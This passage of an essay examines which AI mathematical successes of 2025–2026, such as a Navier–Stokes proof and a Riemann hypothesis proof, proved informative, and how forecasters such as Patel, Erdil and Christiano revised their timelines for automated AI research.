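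The Navier–Stokes problem is more famous than either, but it is harder to use as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of trying an internal model on every open Millennium Prize problem. The agents needed 88 hours for this one, and GPT-6 Astra then wrote the proof in Lean in another 17. Since the company tried the model on all the open prize problems, it was not built only for fluid equations, though OpenAI could still have trained it mainly for mathematics.

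The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems with a similar approach. In the dispute over credit, Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. If any hint about the approach reached the model, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could find the approach by itself.

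Specialised systems also contributed to this progress. Lean confirms many of the new proofs, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on proofs from AlphaProof. Companies have also put far more money into general-purpose models, and a narrow mathematics system with the same resources might have done as well. Still, the record supports the view that the 2025 medal was a better sign of what was coming than the 2024 one, mainly because a general-purpose model won it.

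Even the companies' own researchers found progress hard to predict. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. That may well be true of those techniques. But in November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof, "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*; the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

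### How forecasters now read the mathematics

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. About three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. He describes models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won Olympiad gold in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

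Patel first argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are good at. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields, but replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The gap is serious in mathematics, because the aim is to understand things and settling conjectures is only a means to that. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change improves training, and they don't need a theory of why. Patel then argues that automated AI research would quickly produce systems that are good at everything else, so he doesn't claim that skill at mathematics itself carries over to everything.

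The first stage seems plausible to me only with a qualification about cost.

 

A computer can check a formal proof with certainty, using little computing power. Testing a change to how a company trains its models can take a lot, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A system that makes progress by trying thousands of ideas will therefore make slower progress where each trial takes a lot of computing power.

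Patel also has evidence from outside mathematics. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. This is much closer to what he is trying to forecast than any theorem. Even so, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, and repeats that current models lack basic abilities to learn.

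*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil doubts Patel's second stage. The fast scenario requires AI systems to keep improving AI research through many rounds, with roughly the same computing power and data, before the gains run out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability. He could think so and still be very impressed by the mathematics, and he does expect AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. A model could be excellent at proofs whether or not the gains run out early, so proofs are weak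 evidence on this question.

Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In 2022 he had said that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That increase is too small to explain much of the difference between the two forecasts, so most of it must come from other things he has learned since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, links the many revised forecasts of November 2026 to METR's report.

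### Which successes were informative

With hindsight, the most useful clue to a system's wider abilities was whether anyone had built it for the task. Deep Blue, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof could do only what their designers had prepared them for, so their successes were weak evidence of ability in other subjects. Deep Think and GPT-6.2 Astra can attempt almost anything that can be put into words, so when one of them does something hard, it is at least an open question what else it can do. The clue is less useful when developers train a general-purpose model further for one contest, as Nvidia did.

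How hard people had already tried also mattered. Noga Alon, a leading figure in combinatorics, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. If an easy trick could solve it, someone would probably have found the trick. That reasoning doesn't apply to an obscure Erdős problem that few people have looked at, and in geometry nobody had published a serious attempt with random points before December 2025.

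Sudden improvement was a more useful sign for forecasters than a high score. Chess programs improved for decades as computers got faster, and the 1997 win over Kasparov continued that trend. Language models went from doing badly on an olympiad to winning gold in four months, and ten months later they had progressed to the unit distance problem. A forecaster who looked at that pace would have come closer to predicting 2026 than one who looked at the difficulty of the 2025 problems.

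Success at one task is better evidence about tasks with the same conditions than about other tasks. Olympiad gold, won with answers in ordinary language, suggested that models could meet a standard that only people could check. The new theorems suggest that AI will do well wherever a question is precise and a computer can test the answer. They are much weaker evidence that AI can choose which questions are worth asking.

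These clues come from a handful of cases and are easy to pick out in hindsight. They also overlap, because the general-purpose models were improving fastest and had the most funding. A fair test would apply the clues to successes whose consequences nobody knows yet.

Most forecasters already expect AI to prove more famous conjectures, so one more proof should hardly change anyone's estimate. It would be much more surprising if an AI proposed a theory without being asked and mathematicians then chose to build on it.
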